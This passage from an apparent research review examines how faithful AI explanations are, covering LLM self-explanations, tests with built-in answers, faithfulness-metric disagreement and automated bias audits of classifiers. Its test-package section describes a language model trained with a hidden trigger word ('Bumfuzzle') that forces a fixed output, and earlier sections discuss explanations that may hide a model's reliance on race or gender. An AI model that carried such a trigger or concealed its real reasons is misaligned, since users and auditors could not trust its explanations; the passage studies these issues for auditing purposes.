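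However, when the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's race, sex or age didn't make highly misleading explanations more common, while changing their education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures in their data reflect how hard it is to describe complicated reasons, not an attempt to hide social bias. That may be right for these tasks, but predicting incomes from 1994 census records gives a model little incentive to hide its use of race or sex. The incentive may be stronger in hiring or moderation decisions, where using them would be improper.

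People seem to benefit much less than the predictor models did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth present this as a modest benefit, but it's worrying for an auditor because people became much more confident but barely more accurate.

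Their notes suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition they hadn't discussed. Sometimes a convincing detail misled people. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police officers dangerous.

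Language models that did the same task as the participants gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, which probably explains part of the difference. But on the questions that people also answered, the judge model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gains Mayne and colleagues measured with language models may therefore be weak evidence about human reviewers.

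Two evaluators could also reach different conclusions about the same explanations if they create the new questions differently. People's accuracy rose by 6 points on questions with added background facts, but fell by 2 points on questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

### Whether self-explanations are informative

These tests don't show that reasoning written before the answer is more revealing than a justification written afterwards. Llama 2 70B had a higher correlation on e-SNLI when it explained afterwards (0.411 against 0.304) and a lower one on ComVE (0.172 against 0.238). Hong and Roth found almost no difference. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanation given to the user was a better basis for predictions than the full reasoning, which was about five times as long. Long reasoning can still matter for causal faithfulness, which these comparisons didn't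 measure.

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether a model's account of itself deserves any special trust. Herrewijnen and colleagues think it doesn't, arguing that a model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answers and has no access to information about how it reached them, so real introspection is unlikely. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer it is supposed to explain. They prefer to treat self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, but add that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful one.

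The experiment with swapped explanations counts against the strongest version of this view. If models had no knowledge of their own decisions, a model's explanations should have been no more useful than another model's, but they were slightly more useful in all five families. The advantage was small, which suggests that Herrewijnen and colleagues are still mostly right about where plausible explanations come from.

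The positive and negative findings conflict less than they first appear to, because they answer different questions. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help on average, over all the features that might change, while Matton and colleagues looked at particular factors, including the social group. An explanation can accurately describe how a model weighs experience and qualifications, and so improve most predictions, while leaving out the effect of gender. The second kind of evidence is more relevant to a bias audit. The bake sale and swerving car examples both suggest a real risk that explanations will leave out the effect of social groups, though the data on race and sex in the income task show that this doesn't happen everywhere.

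The choice of measure can also change which explanations look faithful. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) scored explanations from four models in two ways. The first score averages three checks, including whether the model's answer stays the same when the explanation is rewritten to support a different answer. For the second score, the explanation is also rewritten to support a different answer, then given to the model with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the explanation counts as faithful.

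The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations, partly because the researchers labelled only the top quarter of the averaged scores as faithful, regardless of how many explanations passed the other check. But two unrelated measures would also disagree about half the time if the second one passed half of the explanations, so the result gives little reason to think they measure the same thing. The check with the rewritten explanation may partly measure how readily a model follows any reasoning it is given, since a model that always did so would pass every time.

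Dhaini and colleagues also compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by other language models, using them as worked examples in prompts. Those from other models were often the most useful. On a test of recognising sarcasm, average accuracy was 81% with explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini and 56% with the models' own. Choosing the self-explanations that scored highest on either measure of faithfulness, instead of choosing at random, improved average accuracy by only about one percentage point.

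This comparison is better evidence of how well the explanations teach than of whether they are faithful. The examples were questions the model had originally got wrong, and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers. However useful those explanations were in a prompt, they couldn't describe the model's original decisions.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes a more basic objection, that many of these tests measure self-consistency, or how well a model's outputs agree with each other, rather than faithfulness to what happens inside the model. This is a serious concern for someone investigating a model's inner workings. It matters less to an auditor checking whether changing a person's religion changes the decision without the explanation mentioning religion, because the auditor can observe both the decision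 and the explanation from outside the model.

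## How far the faithfulness tests can be trusted

Nobody can observe the true reasons behind a neural network's decision, so researchers can't check a faithfulness test against the right answers. Deletion, insertion and other such tests are only proxies for faithfulness. An attribution method that outscores another on one of these tests may be more faithful, or just better suited to the test.

Researchers get around this by creating cases where they know in advance what a faithful explanation should contain. They can use these cases to check explanation methods directly and to check the faithfulness tests.

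### Planting a shortcut in the training data

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but isn't a proper reason, such as calling a film review positive because it contains "7 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to rely on invented shortcuts and checked whether attributions highlighted them. Two of the team, Filippova and Ebert (2022), describe one example in a blog post of the same name. The team added the nonsense words "zeroa" and "onea" to BERT's vocabulary and inserted them at random places in some film reviews. If a review contained both words, their order decided its label, regardless of the rest of the text. If it contained only one, it kept its original label, so the classifier had to notice both.

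The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut that a classifier might plausibly learn.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the shortcut, and label the copies as the shortcut dictates. In the study, these copies made each dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixture and another on the original data alone.
4. Confirm that the first classifier uses the shortcut, by testing both on new texts that all contain it.
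5. Compute attributions for these texts and count how many of the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step makes the answer known. The classifiers trained on the mixtures got at least 99.7% of the new texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The texts therefore contained no other useful clue to the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

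If $S(x)$ is the set of $k$ planted tokens in text $x$, and $D$ is the set of test texts, the score for an attribution method is its precision:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap S(x)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means the planted tokens always came first. With two planted tokens, a method that always finds one and misses the other scores 0.5.

One dataset consisted of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The table gives results for a single planted word, a word that counts only when another word is also present, and an ordered pair like "zeroa" and "onea".

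| Attribution method | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Input × gradient | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

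The plain gradient was almost perfect for BERT but found the single word only 37% of the time for the LSTM, where input × gradient found it every time. A team that tests its attribution method on one type of classifier could therefore be badly wrong about how well it works on another. Success with one word also didn't guarantee success with two. In the toxicity comments, LIME always found the planted word when there was only one, but its precision for BERT dropped to 0.59 when the word had an effect only alongside a second word.

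Small technical choices mattered just as much. A gradient gives each token a list of numbers, which must be reduced to one score. The table treats the list as a vector and uses its length. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers instead, BERT's precision on the single word fell from 0.99 to 0.41. Two teams could therefore both report using "gradients" and get very different highlights.

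A plain gradient came last for BERT in Manna and Sett's test of adversarial sensitivity, which seemed to favour methods that show the direction of each word's effect. The gradient's success with BERT on the planted shortcuts suggests that this low ranking was due at least partly to the test.

Planted shortcuts are a limited test for bias audits because they decide the label completely. A real bias is usually weaker, as in the invented example, where "Muslim" and "annoying" both matter. A method that always finds a word that decides the label might still rank a moderately influential word low. The study also covers only shortcuts made of words, so it provides little evidence about detecting a bias against a dialect's grammar. Bastings and colleagues warn that other shortcuts might give different results, and their figures come from a single training run.

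### Tests with built-in answers

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a software package. It tests attribution methods the way programmers unit-test code, checking one small piece of behaviour at a time. Most of its tests use small neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they know exactly what each network computes. For a network that only adds up weighted inputs, every method they tried had an error of almost zero.

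One test revealed a mistake in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. The test used a network with some inputs that could not affect its choice of class, so the DeepLIFT method should have given them no weight. Captum's version had an error of 62.9. The error fell to zero after the researchers applied DeepLIFT to the right layer and added a rescaling step from the original design. An auditor could easily have blamed DeepLIFT itself or, worse, trusted the incorrect scores.

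Even with a handmade network, someone still has to define the right explanation. Suppose one input adds 5 to the output and a second input cancels it, so the output is 0. Lee and colleagues define the correct scores by setting inputs to zero in a fixed order, the cancelling input first. Removing the cancelling input raises the output from 0 to 5, so its score is −5. Removing the other input then lowers the output from 5 to 0, so its score is 5. Exact Shapley values average over both orders and give −2.5 and 2.5. Both answers describe the network correctly, but the test counts the Shapley values as errors. (In practice, a sampling version of SHAP still had the lowest error of the seven methods on this network.)

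The package's text test uses a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers trained it to respond with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and otherwise to answer as usual. They also trained a second version more aggressively, which badly damaged its other abilities. It scored 8% on a maths test, compared with about 50% for the original. Both versions always responded correctly to the trigger word. The table shows roughly what share of the positive attribution scores went to that word.

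| Attribution method | Ordinary version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| SHAP (by sampling) | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The trigger word controlled the answers of both versions of the model equally, but every explanation method gave it less than a tenth of the credit in the ordinary version, which is much closer to a model someone would deploy. The methods ranked in the same order in both versions, so the test may still help someone choose between them. Occlusion has a built-in advantage, though, because it works by removing a word, and training made the presence of one word decisive.

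### Testing the tests

Known answers can also show whether a faithfulness test works. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced a measure for this called diagnosticity. Take a pair of explanations of the same prediction, where $u$ is more faithful than $v$. The diagnosticity of a test $F$ is the probability that it gives $u$ the better score:

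$$D(F) = P\big(F(u) > F(v) \,\big|\, u \text{ is more faithful than } v\big) \approx \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[F(u) > F(v)\big]$$

Here $Z$ is a collection of such pairs, and the sum counts the pairs that the test gets right. A test that ranked every pair at random would score 0.5.

To build the pairs, Chan and colleagues needed explanations that were almost certainly unfaithful, so they gave each token a random score. They used LIME, occlusion and two gradient methods for the faithful ones. They made 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two types of classifier, BERT and a CNN (a simpler network). They then tried six tests on the pairs.

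| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.767 | 0.755 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 0.736 | 0.751 | 5 |
| Correlation as words return, least important first | 0.733 | 0.749 | 87 |
| Correlation as words are removed | 0.669 | 0.710 | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the class changes | 0.676 | 0.640 | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 0.081 | 0.105 | 1 |

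Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and also took little compute. The last test, which checks whether deleting one word changes the class, scored only 0.081 because of ties. Deleting any single word rarely changes the class, so the real and random explanations usually both fail, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. The low score therefore means that the test usually doesn't distinguish the two explanations, not that it usually ranks the random one higher. Ties probably also explain why Zhao and Aletras's figure for comprehensiveness was only about half the one here.

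The good scores look less impressive because the tests only had to tell real attributions from random numbers. That is an easy task, and comprehensiveness still failed on nearly a quarter of the pairs. An auditor usually has to choose between two explanations that both look reasonable, and Chan and colleagues didn't test that. They also had to assume that the real attributions were more faithful than the random ones. They proved that if this assumption is wrong for a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, the diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$. They expected $\varepsilon$ to be small but couldn't measure it, and some attribution methods have done worse than random on some classifiers. Two of the methods they used, LIME and occlusion, also work by removing words, which may have raised the deletion tests' scores.

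### Editing a model so that the faithful explanation is known

Random scores don't work for written explanations, because random text isn't an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by editing facts stored in a model. For example, they edit one copy of the model so that it stores Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it stores London. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

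The researchers usually made the edit by putting the new fact in the prompt. They wrote most of the explanations themselves to make sure each one matched its edit. The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. They tried seven tests on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One test, CC-SHAP, compares the input tokens that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. It works for explanations written before or after the answer. The table gives the range and average of each test's eight scores.

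| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.561 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.554 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.549 |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | 0.405 | 0.599 | 0.508 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 | 0.487 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 | 0.460 |
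| Predict the answer from the explanation | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.019 |
| Insert a random word | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test. It beat chance by a small but statistically significant margin in five of the eight measurements. No test significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions, which are the most like real reasoning.

Ties again cause the zeros at the bottom. Both explanations get the same score if the inserted word doesn't change the answer, or if it does but neither explanation mentions it. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of how useful insertions are when an auditor chooses words that matter, such as the names of social groups. The researchers confirmed that yes-or-no scoring was a problem by trying it on other tests. On fact-checking with Qwen, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 when they measured the change in the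 model's prediction score, but 0.008 when they recorded only whether the answer changed.

All of this assumes that the edits worked, meaning that the model absorbed the new fact and used it to answer. The researchers checked this by measuring which explanation in each pair was more predictable to the edited model. It was nearly always the supposedly faithful one for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. Many of the analogy pairs may therefore be mislabeled, and a good test would then score badly on them. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from CC-SHAP's scores of 0.939 with one model and 0.318 with the other, since both come from the analogy task. The check is also fairly weak, because the sentence "Berlin is the capital of France" will be predictable to a model that has read it in its prompt, whether or not the model used the fact.

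The results also changed with the editing method. When the researchers altered Qwen's internal weights instead of its prompt, the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.824 to 0.459 on fact-checking. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores on this task and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But two of the eight scores are close to zero with either method, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Among the other six, the correlation is about −0.37. The experiment is good evidence that the tests are weak, but it doesn't help much in choosing the best one.

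Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoided editing by designing tasks in which the model's output shows which intermediate steps it must have computed. They used these tasks to label 3,066 pieces of written reasoning from ten models. Most tests were again close to chance, and they got worse on longer reasoning. The best test had an AUROC of 0.70, meaning a randomly chosen faithful piece of reasoning scored higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one 70% of the time. The best test for judging single steps had an AUROC of 0.59. Neither of these two tests kept its advantage in other settings, and both needed a lot of computation. Shen et al. (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tried eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning and found the task harder with more advanced models, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

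### Why two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite order

Two tests can disagree even when neither measures poorly. Chan and colleagues used four attribution methods to explain a classifier's prediction for a short, favourable review of a police film. LIME's explanation ranked first and occlusion's last when they were scored by the share of words that had to be deleted to change the predicted class, but the two swapped places when they were scored by sufficiency.

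Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show where such reversals come from. They break a test down into three choices:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, and $\nu$ determines which altered texts $\omega$ the test compares with the original. The rule $\ell$ turns the model's response to each comparison into a score, which defines what counts as success. $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores into one number, usually by averaging them. The researchers rewrote eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

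This accounts for the reversal in the running example, where comprehensiveness favoured "Muslim" and sufficiency favoured "annoying". The two tests differ in the first two choices, so they check different claims:

| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The comment without the word | The word on its own |
| What counts as success | The probability of toxic falls a lot | The probability of toxic stays high |
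| Claim it checks | The decision depended on the word | The word was enough to support the decision |
| Better explanation | "Muslim" | "annoying" |

How a test combines scores can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an auditor swaps each word for two others. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" lowers the probability by 0.22, and swapping it for "Jewish" lowers it by 0.18. Swapping "annoying" for "loud" or "kind" lowers it by, say, 0.02 and 0.35 respectively. "Muslim" ranks higher if the test averages the drops (0.20 against 0.185), but "annoying" ranks higher if the test uses the largest drop (0.35 against 0.22).

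### One requirement left open, or one quantity measured badly

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a highlighted word can't be judged accurate until its meaning is specified. It could mean that the decision depended on the word or that the word was enough to produce the decision. The right reading depends on what the explanation is for, so on this view there is no single correct test.

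Shanklin and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are different quantities, so they would disagree even if both were measured perfectly. The rival view is that faithfulness is a single quantity and the tests are noisy measures of it. Disagreement between tests is then a sign of error, and researchers should look for the test with the least error. Diagnosticity fits this view, since it assumes that one explanation in each pair is simply more faithful.

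That reply works for the running example, where the numbers contain no noise and the rankings still differ. It is less convincing for faithfulness in general. The framework admits only tests that use a model's scores on the original and altered texts, so it isn't surprising that all eight tests share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject that standard, and the disagreement would then be about what faithfulness means. The researchers accept that this dispute is possible and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

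An experiment on written reasoning gives some support to both views. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with four to eight billion parameters to do better on one test and checked whether their scores on other tests rose too. Four of the tests damage or rewrite the reasoning, as described above. Training on one of these improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons (63%) on one dataset and 51 of 72 (71%) on the other. The gains should have carried over nearly every time if the tests measured the same thing well, and about half the time by chance if they had nothing in common.

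A different kind of test makes the model forget the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this test improved scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons, so the tests do seem to have something in common. Sun and colleagues say the four tests that alter the reasoning measure related but distinct properties. But noise would also stop some gains from carrying over between tests, so the experiment can't rule out that all the tests measure the same quantity badly.

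The two views can be combined, because once someone has settled which claim to test, there is a right answer, and a test can get it wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) combines them by defining an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated set of changes to the input and a stated margin of error. The attribution must predict the effects of those changes within that margin, and the model must have encountered changes of that kind in training. An attribution could then be faithful for swapped group names but not for deleted words. Sun similarly concludes that benchmark labels, such as "faithful" in an edited model, depend on how the researchers designed the task, so the field should work out what each test measures and where it fails, and spend less effort looking for a universal score.

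Sometimes the law narrows the choice. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons, which under the official interpretation of the rules must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which compares the applicant with an approved profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The rules help lenders choose the profile, since one of their examples compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. That comparison suits a notice meant to show where an application fell short. The rules don't cover what to do when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk but neither adds any alone, while late payments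 add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### Choosing a test for an audit

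An auditor should start by writing down what the explanation claims, because the claim determines which test is relevant. For highlighted words, the main options are these:

| Claim | Matching test |
|---|---|
| The decision depended on these words | Delete or replace them; the probability should fall |
| These words were enough for the decision | Keep only these words; the probability should hold |
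| Each score gives the size of a word's effect | Compare the scores with the measured changes |
| Nothing else mattered | Change the other words; the probability should hold |

A bias audit usually relies on the last claim, or on the narrower claim that the group named in the text made no difference. Sufficiency is a poor test of this, as the invented comment showed. The direct test is to change the group and keep everything else the same.

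The auditor should then try the test on planted cases that resemble the suspected bias. For example, the auditor could train a copy of the classifier on data in which an invented group name makes the toxic label somewhat more likely, but not certain. The auditor can swap the name to measure how much the copy relies on it, then check whether the test gives better scores to explanations that mention the name. A copy with no planted bias would also show how often the test raises a false alarm.

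A test's score is also less certain when there are fewer cases. Zaman and Srivastava had 200 pairs for their hardest task, so a test has to score about 0.57 before we can be confident that it does better than chance. With 50 pairs, it would need about 0.64.

Even a test that does well on planted cases should be paired with a second test, preferably one that makes a different kind of comparison. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove that its written reasoning is unfaithful, and they recommend adding other tests, such as those that corrupt the reasoning. The auditor should report the two scores separately, since an average would hide any disagreement. If deleting the highlighted words and swapping the group name point to different conclusions about a comment, someone should look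 at that comment before clearing the classifier.

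## Automated bias audits that read explanations

In an automated audit, software applies a fixed rule to each explanation instead of showing it to a person. The rule might compare the words the explanation marks as important with the classifier's mistakes, with the meaning of the predicted class, or with a list of words that name social groups. Each rule detects some biases and misses others.

### Finding suspect words without a list

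Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, designed a misuse detector called MiD, which looks for biased words while a hate speech classifier is still training. It doesn't need a word list. Computing attributions for the whole vocabulary would take too long, so MiD first narrows the search by counting mistakes. For each word $w$, it calculates the false positive proportion, which is the share of all texts containing $w$ that the classifier wrongly calls hateful:

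$$\mathrm{FPP}_w = \frac{FP_w}{FP_w + FN_w + TP_w + TN_w}$$

Among the texts containing $w$, $FP_w$ counts the harmless ones that the classifier calls hateful, $FN_w$ counts the hateful ones it misses, and $TP_w$ and $TN_w$ count the hateful and harmless ones it gets right. Counting takes almost no extra computation because training already produces the predictions. MiD repeats the count every 50 training steps, and a word becomes a candidate if its proportion exceeds 0.65 in at least seven of the last ten counts.

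A high proportion doesn't prove that a word caused the mistakes, since it may appear alongside a word that did. MiD therefore computes explanations for the candidates, which make up about 0.2% of the vocabulary. It masks each candidate word in many variations of the surrounding text and averages the drop in the classifier's score. Words with an average drop above 0.45 go on the final list.

Cai and colleagues tried this on BERT with 22,036 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. MiD listed 32 words, including 12 of the 25 that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. It also found "immigrant" and "liberal", which the manual list lacked. But it listed "nazi" and "terrorist" too, which can be valid evidence of hate, so someone still has to sort the results.

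MiD missed "transgender" and "homosexual", even though the classifier relied on them, because these words mostly contributed to correct predictions and caused few false positives. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left such cases out, because it is extremely difficult to tell a correct prediction made for a bad reason from a justified one without outside information. MiD also depends on the labels being correct. If annotators wrongly label harmless tweets in African-American English as abusive, MiD counts no mistakes when a classifier reproduces those labels.

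The first step can also drop words that the second would have caught. Cai and colleagues offer a proof that any word with enough influence on the false positives must also have a high false positive proportion. But they treat an average over the false positives as if it held for every text containing the word. Suppose 100 posts contain "Muslim" and the classifier wrongly flags 12 of them, each time because the word adds 0.60 to the score. That influence is well above 0.45, but the false positive proportion is 0.12, so MiD drops the word before computing any explanation.

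The researchers penalised the listed words' influence on misclassified posts for the next 1,000 training steps, then lifted the penalty for a final 1,000. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training and 86.9% when they penalised the manual list throughout. The influence of the manually chosen words that MiD had missed also fell by more than half, probably because BERT represents related words in similar ways. An incomplete list may therefore do less harm when used to correct a classifier than when used to report what is wrong with it.

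### Checking whether the words fit the class

*Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) introduced TOWER, which flags individual predictions. TOWER uses LIME to find the most important words, then measures how close each one is in meaning to the name of the predicted class. It measures this with word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near each other. In a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, one embedding gave "Post" a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism", so a prediction that depended on "Post" would look suspicious.

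TOWER combines five kinds of embedding and returns "undefined" if they don't give a clear result. The researchers had no labelled examples to tune it with, so they trained about 1,600 classifiers on increasingly corrupted data and assumed that more corruption meant less trustworthy predictions. They chose the settings that tracked the corruption best. When they corrupted the data by adding a sentence to each class's texts that gave away the class, TOWER's trust scores fell as they had hoped.

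They then compared TOWER with human labels on 328 predictions, of which people had judged 21 untrustworthy. TOWER found 48% of these, but only 14% of its warnings were correct, or about 10 in 70. This was better than the roughly 6% expected from random warnings, but TOWER also recognised only 40% of the trustworthy predictions. Cho and colleagues concluded that it was not effective when judged against human labels. They suspect that general class names were part of the problem, because even words that are good reasons to call a review positive are seldom close in meaning to "positive".

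Three of TOWER's four designers also worked on its successor, TOKI, which Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested with the laptop timings and human labels described earlier. TOKI builds a list of keywords for each class instead of relying on the class name alone:

1. It explains the classifier's correct predictions on the training data and collects the important words for each class.
2. It groups these words into clusters with similar embeddings.
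3. It accepts a cluster as keywords if the cluster's average embedding is close enough to the class name.
4. For a new prediction, it counts each important word as related to the class if the most similar word in the collection is a keyword.
5. It adds up the attribution scores of the related and unrelated words, and trusts the prediction if the related words have at least as high a total.

A word can therefore count as related if its cluster is close to the class name, even if the word itself is not. The table shows results with LIME on 8,086 predictions. The baseline marks a prediction as untrustworthy if the classifier's confidence is below 0.9.

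| Predictions | Number | Labelled untrustworthy | Untrustworthy ones TOKI found | Trustworthy ones TOKI accepted | Untrustworthy ones the baseline found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on religion, film reviews | 358 | 47 | 0.638 | 0.974 | 0.340 |
| Mental health posts | 1,945 | 739 | 0.775 | 0.941 | 0.732 |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 304 | 0.661 | 0.961 | 0.605 |
| Software issue reports | 2,232 | 45 | 0.689 | 0.963 | 0.200 |
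| Six mixed datasets | 245 | 19 | 0.737 | 0.938 | 0.105 |

TOKI is clearly better than the baseline. Its accuracy averaged 92% over the five rows, compared with 77% for the baseline, which is a smaller gain than the 142% improvement given in the paper's abstract. On hate speech, TOKI would flag about 318 of the 3,306 predictions, about 201 of them correctly. A reviewer who read only the flagged explanations would skip nine-tenths of the explanations but miss about 103 of the 304 untrustworthy predictions.

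These results measure only how plausible the explanations are. For the hate speech data, Nguyen Tung and colleagues labelled a prediction trustworthy if annotators had marked at least half of the words in its explanation. They list unfaithful explanations as a threat to their results and respond by trying two other explanation methods, but this only shows which method agrees best with the annotators. Cho and colleagues explicitly assume that LIME's explanations are faithful. If an attribution hides a classifier's reliance on "Muslim", both tools will evaluate the harmless-looking words that remain.

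TOKI could miss a biased prediction even when the attribution is faithful. Suppose annotators had labelled "My Muslim neighbour is annoying" as hate speech, and LIME gave "Muslim" a score of 0.30 and "annoying" 0.20. If only "annoying" counts as related to hate speech, the unrelated total is higher and TOKI flags the prediction. But hateful posts often name the group they attack, and embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear, so "Muslim" could end up among the keywords for hate speech. The related total would then be 0.50, and TOKI would trust the prediction even though the classifier relied most on "Muslim". Nguyen Tung and colleagues don't report results for identity words separately, so it isn't clear how often this happens. TOKI also examines only correct predictions, so it misses harmless comments that a biased classifier wrongly labels as hate speech.

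### Scoring reliance on group names

A more direct rule is to look up the attribution scores of the words that name a social group. Wang and colleagues call this sensitive token reliance. If a text $x$ contains several such tokens, they take the score furthest from zero:

$$\mathrm{STR}(x,c) = a^c_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in S(x)} \left| a^c_j \right|$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of tokens in the text that name a group, and $a^c_j$ is the attribution score of token $j$ for class $c$. The invented comment has only one such token, so its reliance is the score of "Muslim". That score was close to zero in the original attribution but is 0.30 with occlusion.

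Wang and colleagues tested the rule by comparing sensitive token reliance with individual unfairness. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two, which they call the fairness correlation, separately for each combination of predicted class and social group, then averaged the absolute values. A high average means that the explanation gives group names more extreme scores in the predictions that depend most on the group.

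The researchers used comments from Civil Comments and Jigsaw that mentioned a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Each comment named only one group. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to classify the comments. They also tested less biased versions of these models, produced with various techniques. The explanations came from 16 variants of 11 attribution methods, because many methods had one variant that showed the direction of each word's effect and one that didn't.

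The table shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments, with comprehensiveness in percentage points. DecompX works only on models like BERT and traces each token's contribution through the network's layers.

| Explanation | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: fairness correlation | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | – | – |
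| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, strength only | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Occlusion, strength only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Gradient | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and strength-only gradient methods did best on Qwen3-4B. The choice of variant mattered a lot. On BERT, a plain gradient had a fairness correlation of 0.50 when it recorded only strength and 0.06 when it kept the direction. Wang and colleagues think the variants with direction do badly because they have the harder task of getting the direction right. Values as low as 0.02 are no better than chance, because the measure averages absolute values and even random scores would produce about 0.03 with roughly 1,000 comments in each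 combination.

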